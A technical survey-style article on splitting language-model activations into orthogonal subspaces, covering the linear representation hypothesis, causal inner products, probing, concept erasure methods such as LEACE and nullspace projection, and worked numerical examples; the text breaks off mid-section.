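# Orthogonal Subspace Decomposition and Semantic Disentanglement of Neural Network Representations

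## How an activation is split into orthogonal parts

A neural network passes an input through a series of layers to produce an output. At each layer, the network computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for the whole input or for each token (a word or piece of a word) in it. The number of entries in this vector, d, ranges from several hundred in small language models to many thousands in large ones. In a transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models, researchers most often study the residual stream, a vector to which each layer adds its output.

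Orthogonal subspace decomposition means writing an activation as a sum of parts that are at right angles to one another. The usual goal is semantic disentanglement, where each part carries one concept (the gender of a noun, say, or the language of a sentence) and can change without changing the others. Simple arithmetic guarantees the right angles, but not that each part carries one concept. For that, researchers also need human labels, pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, experiments on the network's output, or regularities in the activations themselves.

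### Concepts as directions

A direction is a vector of length one. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a concept as a direction, and the strength of the concept is how far the activation extends along that direction. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the activation for an input involving concepts C₁ to Cₙ as the sum h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where cᵢ is the vector for concept Cᵢ.

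The best-known early evidence for the linear representation hypothesis came from word vectors in 2013, where the vector from "queen" to "king" was nearly the same as the vector from "woman" to "man". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They also warn that the evidence is less consistent than this popularity suggests. One well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the items on analogy tests like the king and queen example, but under 30% on a larger benchmark.

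The strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, is false because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which requires two dimensions. The weak form, that some features are directions, has plenty of support, but each piece of evidence covers one feature in one model. Lee and colleagues conclude that such a claim has a definite meaning only when its author specifies the model, layer, dataset and exact definition of the feature.

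The weekday circle is another reason to work with subspaces as well as single directions. A subspace contains every vector formed by scaling and adding a given set of directions. A line through the origin is a one-dimensional subspace, and a plane through the origin is a two-dimensional one.

### The split itself

Take an activation h and any direction v. The dot product h·v multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, and it measures how far h reaches along v. The split is

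h = (h·v)v + [h − (h·v)v].

The first term is the projection of h onto v. The bracketed term is the residual component, which is what remains of h after subtracting the projection, and is different from the residual stream. The two are orthogonal because v·[h − (h·v)v] = h·v − (h·v)(v·v), which is zero since v·v = 1. By the Pythagorean theorem, their squared lengths add up to the squared length of h.

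Let h = (2, 1, 2), with squared length 4 + 1 + 4 = 9. Its projection onto v = (1, 0, 0) is (2, 0, 0) and the residual component is (0, 1, 2), with squared lengths 4 and 5. For v = (0, 0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, so the projection is (0, 1.32, 1.76) and the residual component is (2, −0.32, 0.24). Their squared lengths are 4.84 and 4.16, which also sum to 9. In both splits the parts add up to exactly h, as they would for a direction drawn at random, so any reason to think that a direction represents a concept must come from outside the formula.

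For a subspace of k dimensions, put k mutually orthogonal directions side by side as the columns of a matrix U. Then

h = UUᵀh + (I − UUᵀ)h,

where I is the identity matrix and ᵀ marks the transpose. Uᵀh lists the k dot products, and multiplying by U turns them back into a vector. The two directions in the example are themselves orthogonal, so they can serve together as U. The plane that they span holds (2, 1.32, 1.76), with squared length 8.84, and only (0, −0.32, 0.24), with squared length 0.16, lies outside it. One freedom remains even after the subspace is fixed. Rotating the columns of U within the subspace leaves UUᵀ exactly as it was, so a method that finds the right plane has not yet found any meaningful axes inside it.

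Directions estimated from data are seldom orthogonal. *ORBIT* (2026), a paper on steering language models toward several styles at once, reports the cosines between directions for tones of writing at one layer. The cosine is the dot product of two directions, which is 0 at a right angle and 1 when they coincide. It was −0.45 between "concise" and "expert", and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic". An analyst can make a second direction w orthogonal to the first direction v by subtracting the part of w that lies along v, which gives w − (w·v)v, and rescaling the result to length one. But this assigns everything the two directions share to v, and the analyst chooses which direction comes first.

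Forcing the parts to be orthogonal can also be the wrong fix when the network's own concept directions are not orthogonal. Suppose a network represents one concept along W₁ = (1, 0) and another along W₂ = (0.6, 0.8), so that h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. The orthogonal projection of h onto W₁ has length x₁ + 0.6x₂, which mixes both concepts. Taking the dot product of h with (1, −0.75) recovers x₁ alone, because that vector's dot product is 1 with W₁ and 0 with W₂. Keeping x₁W₁ and discarding x₂W₂ is an oblique projection, because the two parts are not at right angles. The vector that reads the first concept, (1, −0.75), therefore differs from W₁, the vector one would add to strengthen it.

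Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, treat that as a difference in kind, because vectors for reading and vectors for adding change in different ways when the activations are written in new coordinates. A change of coordinates can also destroy right angles. Rotation and uniform rescaling preserve them, but doubling the first coordinate turns the orthogonal pair (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose dot product is 3. The angle between two activation vectors therefore depends on the inner product used to measure it, and the ordinary dot product is only one option.

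### Right angles, correlation and independence

In technical conversation, people often use "orthogonal" to mean "unrelated", and the word covers at least three different properties. In the strict sense, two directions v and w are orthogonal when their dot product is zero (vᵀw = 0). This depends only on the two directions, so one can check it without running the network.

Zero correlation concerns the data. Run many inputs through the network and record two numbers for each, vᵀh and wᵀh. Their covariance, the average product of their deviations from their means, works out to vᵀΣw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Take two dimensions and

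Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]].

The coordinate axes v = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1) are orthogonal, but their covariance vᵀΣw is 1. Each coordinate has variance 2, so their correlation is 0.5, and an input that is high on one axis tends to be high on the other. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are also orthogonal, but their covariance is zero. Two directions can also have zero covariance without being orthogonal. For example, v = (1, 0) and w = (1, −2) have zero covariance and meet at about 63 degrees.

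Part of the confusion comes from statisticians, who call uncorrelated variables orthogonal because covariance behaves like a dot product between mean-centered variables. *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality* (2023) relates partial orthogonality to partial correlation. Two vectors are partially orthogonal given a set of others if they are orthogonal after their projections onto the span of that set are subtracted. For random variables, the corresponding condition is zero partial correlation.

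Traits can occur together even when the directions that represent them are orthogonal. Researchers add steering vectors to activations to push a model's output toward a trait. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) makes these vectors orthogonal before combining them, which reduces interference between traits but does not remove it. Warmth and sycophancy still interfere because, even with orthogonal axes, almost no training examples fall in the "warm and not sycophantic" quadrant.

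Statistical independence is stronger than zero correlation because it requires that knowing one number gives no information about the other. For example, when points are spread evenly around a circle of radius one, their horizontal and vertical coordinates lie along orthogonal axes. The correlation between the coordinates is zero, since every point with a positive product has a mirror image with a negative one. But the coordinates are not independent. They satisfy x² + y² = 1, so the value of x determines y up to its sign.

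Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, prove the general point as a lemma. They consider an image classifier whose output is w·h and a concept whose strength is c·h. In three or more dimensions, w·h and c·h can be dependent even when w and c are orthogonal, and they can be independent when w and c are not. The proof of the first case uses the circle argument on a sphere. For the second, they take two slices of the sphere, at equal distances on opposite sides of the centre along c, and pair up points from the two slices that have the same value of w·h. A coin toss then decides which point of a pair to use, so it determines the concept's strength without affecting the classifier's output. They therefore test for dependence statistically instead of inferring it from the angle between w and c.

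### Parts that meet again in a later layer

None of these three properties concerns what the network does next. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives a common definition of disentanglement, in which feature directions are orthogonal, "so changing one leaves the others untouched". This is correct at the layer where the change happens, because adding αv to h changes the reading along w by α(v·w), which is zero when v and w are orthogonal. It is not guaranteed after the next nonlinear step.

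If the entries of an activation (a, b) are each 0 or 1, a unit in the next layer that computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, outputs 1 when both entries are 1 and 0 otherwise. This is the logical AND, as *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) notes. The axes for a and b are orthogonal, and a and b may even be drawn independently, but changing a from 0 to 1 changes the unit's output only when b is 1. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes single layers of ReLU units whose outputs make every pairwise AND of a large set of features readable at once, provided that few of the features are active together.

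Normalisation also couples the parts. Many transformers divide an activation by its overall size before the next computation, so changing one part rescales the others. For example, dividing h = (2, 1, 2) by its length, 3, turns the last two entries into 0.33 and 0.67. If the first entry were 6 instead of 2, they would become 0.16 and 0.31.

Causal separation is a further, distinct property. It holds when changing one component affects only how the network handles that component's concept, whatever the other components are. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the effects of two features in a language model can simply add up, as if each feature acted on its own subspace, even though intervening on either feature still changes concepts unrelated to it.

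### How much orthogonality comes free

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly orthogonal, so near-orthogonality alone is not very informative, even about geometry. To estimate the typical cosine between two random unit vectors in d dimensions, rotate the space so that the first lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first entry of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d entries sum to 1 and all have the same distribution, so the squared cosine averages 1/d, and a typical cosine is about 1/√d in size. At d = 4,096 that is 1/64, or about 0.016, which corresponds to an angle within about one degree of a right angle. A measured cosine of 0.05 would look like orthogonality on any plot, even though it is about three times the typical size for random directions.

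*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* used this argument against a result from Park and colleagues, who had reported that, under an inner product they chose, the vector for "animal" is orthogonal to the vector from "animal" to "mammal", and likewise for other hierarchies. The critics repeated the analysis with categories filled with unrelated objects, and with the vectors of an untrained model, and got much the same result. They also found that words for joy were nearly orthogonal to sadness, though one would expect them to point in the opposite direction.

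In the discussion under a companion post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, the criticised team accepted that its first version had lacked baselines and pointed to new ones. When a random vector replaced the true parent concept, the cosine was no longer near zero. But Lee and colleagues observe that this contrast shows little. If m is the vector for "mammal" and r is a random parent, then m·r is close to zero, so (m − r)·r is roughly −r·r, which is far from zero whatever the model has learned. A baseline has to reproduce the structure of the comparison, including the subtraction.

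A d-dimensional space has room for at most d exactly orthogonal directions, but the number of nearly orthogonal ones grows exponentially with d. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not orthogonal. This works as long as few features are active at the same time, because the overlaps then add only a little noise to the reading of each feature. Superposition also makes the direction of a given feature harder to find. One reason, given in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), is that a direction estimated from a limited set of examples can pick up other features that happen to occur in the same examples.

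A study of word representations from October 2026 gives a good idea of how small an overlap can be and still mean something. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, took 78 word forms that occur as both noun and verb, such as "walk", and 49 nouns that occur as both subject and object. They ran six language models of widths 768 to 2,048 on ordinary English text and averaged the activations for each word i in each class c. Then they wrote each average as

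M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c).

Here μ is the overall mean, α(i) is the part specific to word i that is the same in both classes, β(c) is the part shared by all words in class c, and γ(i, c) is the remainder, specific to word i in class c. The averaging makes the last three terms uncorrelated across the table of words and classes, but it doesn't guarantee that they point in orthogonal directions, so that has to be measured.

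The measure of overlap is the share of the word parts' squared length that lies along the class direction. Because it uses squared length, its chance level is 1/d rather than 1/√d, or about 0.0005 at width 2,048. In the final layer, the measured shares ranged from 0.0033 to 0.0067, so deleting the class direction would keep more than 99% of the word parts' squared length. The shares were still 3.9 to 13.0 times the chance level, so the two parts are weakly related. In both model families, this multiple rose with width, mostly because the chance level fell while the overlap stayed about the same.

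The remainder γ was much less cleanly separated. Between 7% and 24% of it lay in the span of the word and class parts, which is 3.5 to 11.2 times chance. Some of the word-by-class interaction in γ may come from the networks rather than from English. When Houghton and colleagues trained small ReLU networks on artificial languages with no such interaction, they still detected an interaction in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected from false positives. Purely linear networks cannot create an interaction from additive inputs.

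### Reading, erasing and swapping

If angles cannot establish what a component means, one has to test it, and three tests recur throughout the research.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a concept from activations. It is usually linear, which means it computes w·h + b, with w and b fitted to labelled examples, and predicts that the concept is present when the result is positive. Houghton and colleagues removed each word's own average and the shared class direction from the activations, then trained a probe on the remainder. If the shared direction had held all the information about class, the probe would have been right half the time. In the largest model of each family, it distinguished noun uses from verb uses with 90% and 94% accuracy, and subjects from objects with 80% and 84%. When the researchers shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to about 50%. The class direction was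 a real average difference between nouns and verbs, but the probe could still distinguish them accurately without it.

A reading may fail only because the researcher looked for the wrong concept. Lee and colleagues give the example of a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "mine" and "yours", which describe the same board from the perspective of the player to move, reached 99%. A successful reading shows that the information is in the activation, but the network may never use it.

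The second test is concept erasure, which changes the activations so that a concept can no longer be read from them. The simplest attempt removes the component of h in the subspace U, keeping only (I − UUᵀ)h. Researchers can then train a fresh probe to check whether the concept is still readable, and the noun-and-verb result shows how easily it may be. They can also check whether the network's behaviour changes. If it does, the network was using something in that subspace, though not necessarily the concept they labelled, since everything else in the subspace was removed too. The formula sets the component to zero, which may be an extreme value if the activations cluster far from the origin. Replacing the component with its average value is often a milder intervention.

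The third test, the interchange intervention, replaces a component with its value from another input. Given a base activation h and a source activation s, the network continues from

UUᵀs + (I − UUᵀ)h.

With h = (2, 1, 2), s = (0, 3, 1) and the first axis as the subspace, the result is (0, 1, 2). If the subspace carries only the gender of a noun, for example, the output should follow the source's gender and otherwise stay as it was for the base. This prediction is more demanding than those of the other two tests because it specifies the new output, not just that the model's behavior will be disrupted.

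Probing, erasing and swapping can give different results, as the AND unit shows. A probe reads the value of a perfectly from the first coordinate. Erasing a, or swapping in a different value, has no effect on the output when b is 0, so someone who tested only such inputs would conclude that the network ignores a. When b is 1, the same swap flips the output. A swap therefore has to be tested on many combinations of base and source inputs before it supports a general claim.

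Some combinations are also suspect in themselves. If nearly all the warm text a model has seen is also sycophantic, an activation that combines the warmth of one text with the candour of another may be unlike any the model produces on its own. The model's response to it may then involve computations that ordinary inputs never trigger.

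## Word pairs and the choice of inner product

One of the oldest ways to choose a direction is to subtract one word's vector from another's. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) did this in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, and asked which definition of a right angle suits the resulting directions.

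The analysis covers only the model's last step. By then the network has turned the text so far, x, into a final activation λ(x). The network also has a fixed output vector γ(y) for each token y in its vocabulary. The probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). In Llama 2, both vectors have 4,096 entries, and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

### Directions from pairs

In this work, a concept is anything one can change in the output while keeping the rest fixed. Word pairs such as ("king", "queen") and ("actor", "actress") ideally differ only in gender. To estimate the direction for gender, Park and colleagues averaged differences such as γ("queen") − γ("king") and γ("actress") − γ("actor") over 11 pairs. They did the same for 26 other concepts, including plurals, verb endings, capital cities and translation between languages, with 4 to 63 pairs each. Both words had to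 be single tokens, which ruled out "princess" because Llama 2 splits it into "prin" and "cess".

The differences between paired words can be averaged even if they point in unrelated directions, so the researchers left out each pair in turn, estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs, and measured how far the omitted pair's difference extended along it. For 26 of the 27 concepts, it extended much farther than the differences between 100,000 random pairs of words. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, as in "bus" and "seats".

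Whoever chose the word pairs determined what each direction means. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* points out that "king" and "queen" differ not only in gender but also in their first letter and their rank in a deck of cards. Only the other pairs in the list single out gender as the intended difference.

### The input side and the output side

The difference between two output vectors works as a probe. When one takes the ratio of two next-word probabilities, the normalising sum cancels, which leaves

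log [P("queen" | x) / P("king" | x)] = λ(x)·[γ("queen") − γ("king")].

A probe trained on ordinary text could also learn correlations in that text, for instance if French text were mostly about men. The word-pair direction avoids this because it uses no running text. In a test on Wikipedia passages, the French-to-Spanish direction separated the two languages, and the male-to-female direction did not.

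An input-side direction is the difference between two final activations, such as those for "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". Adding this direction to λ(x) should make "queen" more likely relative to "king" without making the French "roi" more likely relative to "king". It must therefore have a positive dot product with the output-side direction for gender and a zero dot product with the one for language. This is the same distinction between a vector for adding and a vector for reading as in the earlier discussion of oblique projections.

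The requirement applies only to concepts that can vary independently, which Park and colleagues call causally separable. Gender and the choice between English and French qualify, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian do not, because no word can be both French and Russian in the required sense. Sentence pairs that differ in exactly one concept are hard to find, so the researchers needed an inner product to calculate input-side directions from output-side ones.

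### Why the ordinary angle is arbitrary

Suppose the space has two dimensions and the vocabulary has four words, with output vectors "king" (0, 0), "queen" (1, 0), "roi" (0, 1) and "reine" (1, 1). Gender lies along (1, 0) and language along (0, 1), at a right angle. A context with λ = (2, 1) gives the four words scores of 0, 2, 1 and 3. Now multiply every output vector by A and every context vector by the transpose of its inverse:

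A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]],  A⁻ᵀ = [[1, 0], [−1, 1]].

The words move to (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1), and the context moves to (2, −1). The scores are still 0, 2, 1 and 3, so every prediction is the same. But gender now lies along (1, 0) and language along (1, 1), 45 degrees apart. The training objective depends only on the predictions, so its value is the same for both versions.

Some structure is preserved, so the step from "roi" to "reine" is still parallel to the step from "king" to "queen". The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a 2024 "all-or-none" theorem, by which, under certain conditions, linear properties hold either in all models with the same output distribution or in none. This guarantee does not extend to right angles.

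The same freedom exists inside the network. An ordinary attention head compares "query" vectors with "key" vectors by dot products, so one can apply any invertible matrix to the queries and undo it in the keys without changing the result. Yao and colleagues conclude that cosines between keys describe a particular set of weights, not the function the model computes. They accept that the geometry of a trained model is a fact about that model, but argue that any broader claim requires showing that the geometry is stable across training runs.

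### An inner product from the vocabulary

A causal inner product makes the output-side directions γ_W and γ_Z of any two causally separable concepts W and Z orthogonal. It has the form ⟨v, w⟩ = vᵀMw, where M is a symmetric positive definite matrix, so γ_WᵀMγ_Z = 0. The vector Mγ_W then has a zero dot product with γ_Z for every concept Z separable from W, and a positive one with γ_W. If there are enough separable concepts to span the space, Mγ_W is the input-side direction for W.

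We can estimate M from d mutually separable concepts in a d-dimensional space. Let G be the matrix whose columns are the concepts' output-side directions, scaled to length one under M. Then GᵀMG = I, so M = (GGᵀ)⁻¹, and the columns of MG are the input-side directions.

The next step needs an assumption about words. If someone draws a word uniformly from the vocabulary, learning that it is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. (In running text, where some words are far more common, this may be false.) Park and colleagues therefore assume that readings along two separable input-side directions are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. With Σ as the covariance matrix of the output vectors, this means that (MG)ᵀΣ(MG) is diagonal. Since MG = (Gᵀ)⁻¹, inverting both sides gives

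GᵀΣ⁻¹G = D,

where D is also diagonal. So Σ⁻¹ makes these d directions orthogonal whatever D is. The assumption leaves D undetermined, and Park and colleagues set it to the identity, which gives M = Σ⁻¹.

In the transformed four-word example, Σ = ¼[[2, 1], [1, 1]] and Σ⁻¹ = 4[[1, −1], [−1, 2]]. The inner product of (1, 0) and (1, 1) under Σ⁻¹ is 4(1 − 1) = 0, so gender and language are orthogonal again. Any invertible A leaves this inner product unchanged, because (Av)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(Aw) = vᵀΣ⁻¹w. This is an advantage over the ordinary dot product, since the result is the same for all equivalent versions of a model.

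Using Σ⁻¹ is the same as whitening the output vectors (multiplying them by Σ^(−1/2) so that they vary equally in every direction) and then taking ordinary dot products. LEACE, a concept-erasure method covered in the next section, also uses the covariance of the data.

### What the heatmaps showed

Park and colleagues plotted the size of the inner product for every pair of the 27 concepts. Under the causal inner product, most pairs were close to zero, and the exceptions formed blocks of related concepts, mainly the ten verb concepts and the four language pairs. Capitalisation overlapped with every language pair except French-to-Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish have similar rules for capital letters while German capitalises all nouns.

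The ordinary inner product also did fairly well in Llama 2, which surprised Park and colleagues. Most separable concepts were nearly orthogonal under it. But it showed word frequency overlapping with many concepts that should have been separable from it, and it failed to show the overlap between English-to-French and the other pairs that involve French. In Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, the heatmap for the causal inner product still showed a sensible pattern, but the one for the ordinary inner product did not. Park and colleagues suggest this may be because Gemma uses the same vectors for input and output words.

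This inner product may only make concepts look separate, because orthogonality is part of its definition. For any d linearly independent directions, meaningful or not, (GGᵀ)⁻¹ satisfies that definition. The testable claim is that Σ⁻¹, which the researchers calculated without reference to any concept, also makes the concept directions orthogonal. Even if it does, this is weak evidence that the concepts are separate, because whitening spreads the word vectors out and unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway.

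The alignment of the omitted pairs is better evidence, because random vectors would not share a direction. The overlaps are also better evidence. Suppose each language adds its own vector to its words, and the vectors E, F, G and S for English, French, German and Spanish are orthogonal and equally long. Then F − E and G − F have a cosine of −0.5, while F − E and S − G have a cosine of zero. The causal heatmap shows this pattern, with English-to-French overlapping French-to-German but not German-to-Spanish. This indicates that different French words share a component, which the ordinary inner product mostly hid.

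The researchers also intervened on the model by adding multiples of Σ⁻¹γ_W, the calculated input-side direction for gender, to the final activation for "Long live the". The most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen", and "king" eventually fell out of the top five. The odds of "King" against "king" barely changed. This is a useful demonstration of control, but it is hardly independent of the heatmap. No layers follow the final activation, so the change in the log-odds for a pair that differs in Z can be calculated without running the model. It is the inner product of that pair's difference with γ_W under Σ⁻¹.

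### Animals, mammals and nested categories

Many concepts, such as "is an animal", have no natural opposite, so no list of word pairs defines them. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (published at ICLR 2025), Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) represented each such feature with its own vector in the whitened space.

Park and colleagues start from the idea that adding the vector for "animal" to the final activation should make animal words more likely without favouring dogs over cats. The change in the log-odds of "dog" against "cat" is proportional to the difference between their dot products with the animal vector, so every animal word must have the same dot product with that vector. Words for other things should have a dot product of zero with it. Park and colleagues then choose the animal vector's length so that its square equals the dot product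 shared by the animal words.

Mammals are animals, so the mammal vector should have this same dot product with the animal vector. Subtracting gives the prediction

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0.

For example, ℓ_animal could be (1, 0) and ℓ_mammal (1, 1). Then ℓ_animal is orthogonal to the difference ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal = (0, 1), which represents what makes an animal a mammal, but not to ℓ_mammal itself. By the same reasoning, ℓ_animal should be orthogonal to the difference between ℓ_bird and ℓ_mammal.

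The test used WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. In Gemma 2B, Park and colleagues estimated vectors for 593 noun and 364 verb categories from some of each category's words and tested them on the rest. Members of a category should score 1 and non-members 0. The held-out nouns scored near 1 and random words near 0. This pattern disappeared when the researchers shuffled the word vectors. Results in Llama 3 8B were similar.

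The shuffling result supports the existence of category vectors, but it doesn't show that the right angles are informative. The critics' results with nonsense categories follow from the arithmetic of averages. Suppose whitening makes all word vectors orthogonal with length one, and let a category's vector be the average of its members. For a category of n words, the average's squared length and its dot product with the average of any subset of those words are both 1/n. The prediction therefore holds for any list inside a longer list, whatever the words mean. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* gives an example with six letters sorted into invented classes called "bleggs" and "rubes", although the post uses sums, which, unlike averages, don't satisfy the animal–mammal relation. Gemma has far more words than its 2,048 dimensions, so there the relation would hold only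 approximately, with errors of around 1/√2,048, or 0.02.

A reader commenting under *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* raises a smaller problem with the best-known plot, which shows words against "animal" and "mammal" axes. The reader says the code subtracts the animal part from the mammal vector before drawing the second axis, so the axes are perpendicular by construction.

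Later work keeps the hierarchy but relies less on exact orthogonality. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives a hierarchical pattern from how often words appear near one another. The directions of greatest variation separate broad branches of WordNet, and directions of smaller variation separate finer branches. The pattern appears in simple word vectors and in large language models, and it does not require concept directions to be exactly orthogonal. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that the method of Park and colleagues cannot handle names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth". It instead fits linear maps from a member's activation at one layer to its category's activation at a later layer. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) starts from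 the causal inner product, which shows the product's influence but does not test it.

### When training produces right angles

The ordinary inner product worked so well in Llama 2 that its success is surprising if the choice is arbitrary. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation based on training. In its simplified model of language, each next word stands for one combination of yes-or-no concepts, and a context fixes some of the concepts and leaves the others open.

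Their theorem concerns two concepts, i and j, with no chain of dependencies between them. It assumes that every combination of concepts has positive probability, that training covers all combinations and contexts, and that the network has learned the relevant probabilities exactly. Revealing j in the context then leaves the log-odds of i unchanged. These log-odds are the dot product of the context vector with an output-side difference for i. Subtracting their value without j from their value with j gives zero, so the input-side difference for j is orthogonal to the output-side difference for i.

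This holds in any coordinates, because A and A⁻ᵀ cancel. A right angle between two output-side directions also requires each concept's input-side and output-side directions to coincide. Jiang and colleagues prove that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, aligns these directions in a simplified part of the training problem if the vectors start orthogonal and equal in length. The ordinary inner product is special because of the training procedure, since the predictions alone don't single it out.

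In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between the two sides was 0.97 to 0.99. But the directions for different concepts tended to be nearly orthogonal even when the concepts depended on each other. The match between the two sides was weaker in Llama 2. Jiang and colleagues warn that real words may not correspond to unique combinations of concepts, in which case the proof does not apply.

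### Removing what two words share

The vectors of related words can overlap because they share an identifiable component. For example, if "vegetable" is (1, 0, 0), "eggplant" is (1, 1, 0) and "tomato" is (1, 0, 1), then "eggplant" and "tomato" have a cosine of 0.5. Subtracting their projections onto "vegetable" leaves the remainders (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are orthogonal, so "eggplant" and "tomato" are partially orthogonal given "vegetable". If the hierarchical prediction holds, the mammal vector minus the animal vector is a remainder of the same kind.

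*Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality* applies this idea to the text vectors of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. After the span of "purple" and "vegetable" was removed from the vectors, "eggplant" had a low average cosine similarity with random test words. Partial orthogonality also satisfies most of the axioms of conditional independence, so one can look for a smallest set of words that accounts for a given word's overlaps with all the others.

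The exact version of that search fails when there are many more words than dimensions. A word's vector then usually lies in the span of the other words' vectors, and any set that removes every overlap must reproduce the whole vector, leaving no remainder to interpret. The researchers therefore require only that the average cosine between remainders be zero. This makes the search practical, but positive and negative overlaps can cancel in an average, so the remainders of two words may still overlap a good deal.

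## Gender in BERT and speakers in HuBERT

Word pairs suit concepts with clear opposites, but not the occupations in a set of biographies or the speakers in a set of recordings. For these, researchers label many activations and use the labels to estimate a subspace. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, compared five ways of estimating such subspaces in BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, and HuBERT, a speech model trained on audio without transcripts. The subspace found for a concept depended heavily on the method.

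### Four measures

Each method produces a projection that splits an activation into a part inside the concept's subspace and a part outside it. Naowarat and colleagues trained linear probes on both parts to predict the concept itself and a second concept.

| Measure | Definition | Best value | Worst value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Accuracy on the concept, inside the subspace | Accuracy on the whole activation | Accuracy of always guessing the commonest class |
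| Leakage | Accuracy on the concept, outside the subspace | Accuracy of always guessing the commonest class | Accuracy on the whole activation |
| Purity | Error rate on the second concept, inside the subspace | Error rate of always guessing the commonest class | Error rate on the whole activation |
| Interference | Error rate on the second concept, outside the subspace | Error rate on the whole activation | Error rate of always guessing the commonest class |

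A subspace contains its concept if retention is high and leakage is low. It is disentangled from the second concept if purity is high and interference is low. The limits follow because a linear projection cannot add information, although a probe with fewer inputs sometimes generalises slightly better and beats the "best" value by up to three points.

Naowarat and colleagues estimated the subspace on one set of data, trained the probes on another and tested them on a third. Earlier erasure studies often used the same data for the first two steps, which matters a great deal.

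### From a gender direction to exact erasure

In 2016, the usual approach was to find one gender direction and subtract it. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) took ten word pairs such as "she" and "he" and computed the principal components of the differences between their 300-dimensional vectors, meaning the directions along which those differences vary most. One component accounted for most of the variation, so they treated it as the gender direction and split every word vector into a part along it and an orthogonal remainder. In these vectors, "receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football", and by their measure the gender component accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball".

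Subtracting hand-picked directions leaves much of the gender information in place. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) labelled thousands of words as male-biased or female-biased by their position on the "he"–"she" axis. After they removed ten word-pair directions like those from 2016, a linear classifier still recovered the labels with 80.7% accuracy.

Their alternative, iterative nullspace projection, learns the directions to remove. It trains a linear classifier for the concept, removes each activation's component along the classifier's weight vector, and trains a new classifier on what remains. This continues until no classifier beats guessing, and each new weight vector is orthogonal to all previous ones. Accuracy fell from 100% to 54.4% after ten rounds and to 49.3% after 35. For BERT's activations on biographies, the researchers used 300 classifiers.

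*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) attributes the need to remove so many directions to the use of a support vector machine, which sets its boundary by the points closest to it. Removing its direction guarantees that no perfect linear classifier remains. But if the other points are spread unevenly, a new classifier may still separate most of them.

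Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure), showed that no linear classifier can predict a concept better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every class of that concept has the same average activation. Equivalently, every entry of the activation has zero covariance with every label.

One half of the proof uses the fact that a linear classifier's average output over a class is its output at the class's average activation. With a convex loss, replacing each activation by its class average therefore cannot raise the expected loss. If all the class averages are equal, every input is the same after this replacement, so the classifier can do no better than a constant prediction.

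An eraser therefore only has to remove the differences between class averages, which span at most k − 1 dimensions for k classes. LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 parts of speech from BERT. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions and still left some of the information.

### Five estimators on one example

Suppose an activation (x₁, x₂) is centred on zero and its label is +1 or −1 equally often. Let the covariance matrix of the activations be

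Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]],

and let their covariance with the label be c = (1, 0). The class averages are then (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The second entry has the same average in both classes, but it is correlated with the first.

Multinomial logistic regression fits a weight vector for each class. A class's score is the dot product of its weight vector with the activation, plus a constant. The weight vectors span the concept subspace. If both classes here have bell-shaped distributions with the same covariance, the best weights point along (2, −1). The weight on x₂ is negative because x₂ carries some of the same noise as x₁, so subtracting x₂ cancels some of that noise.

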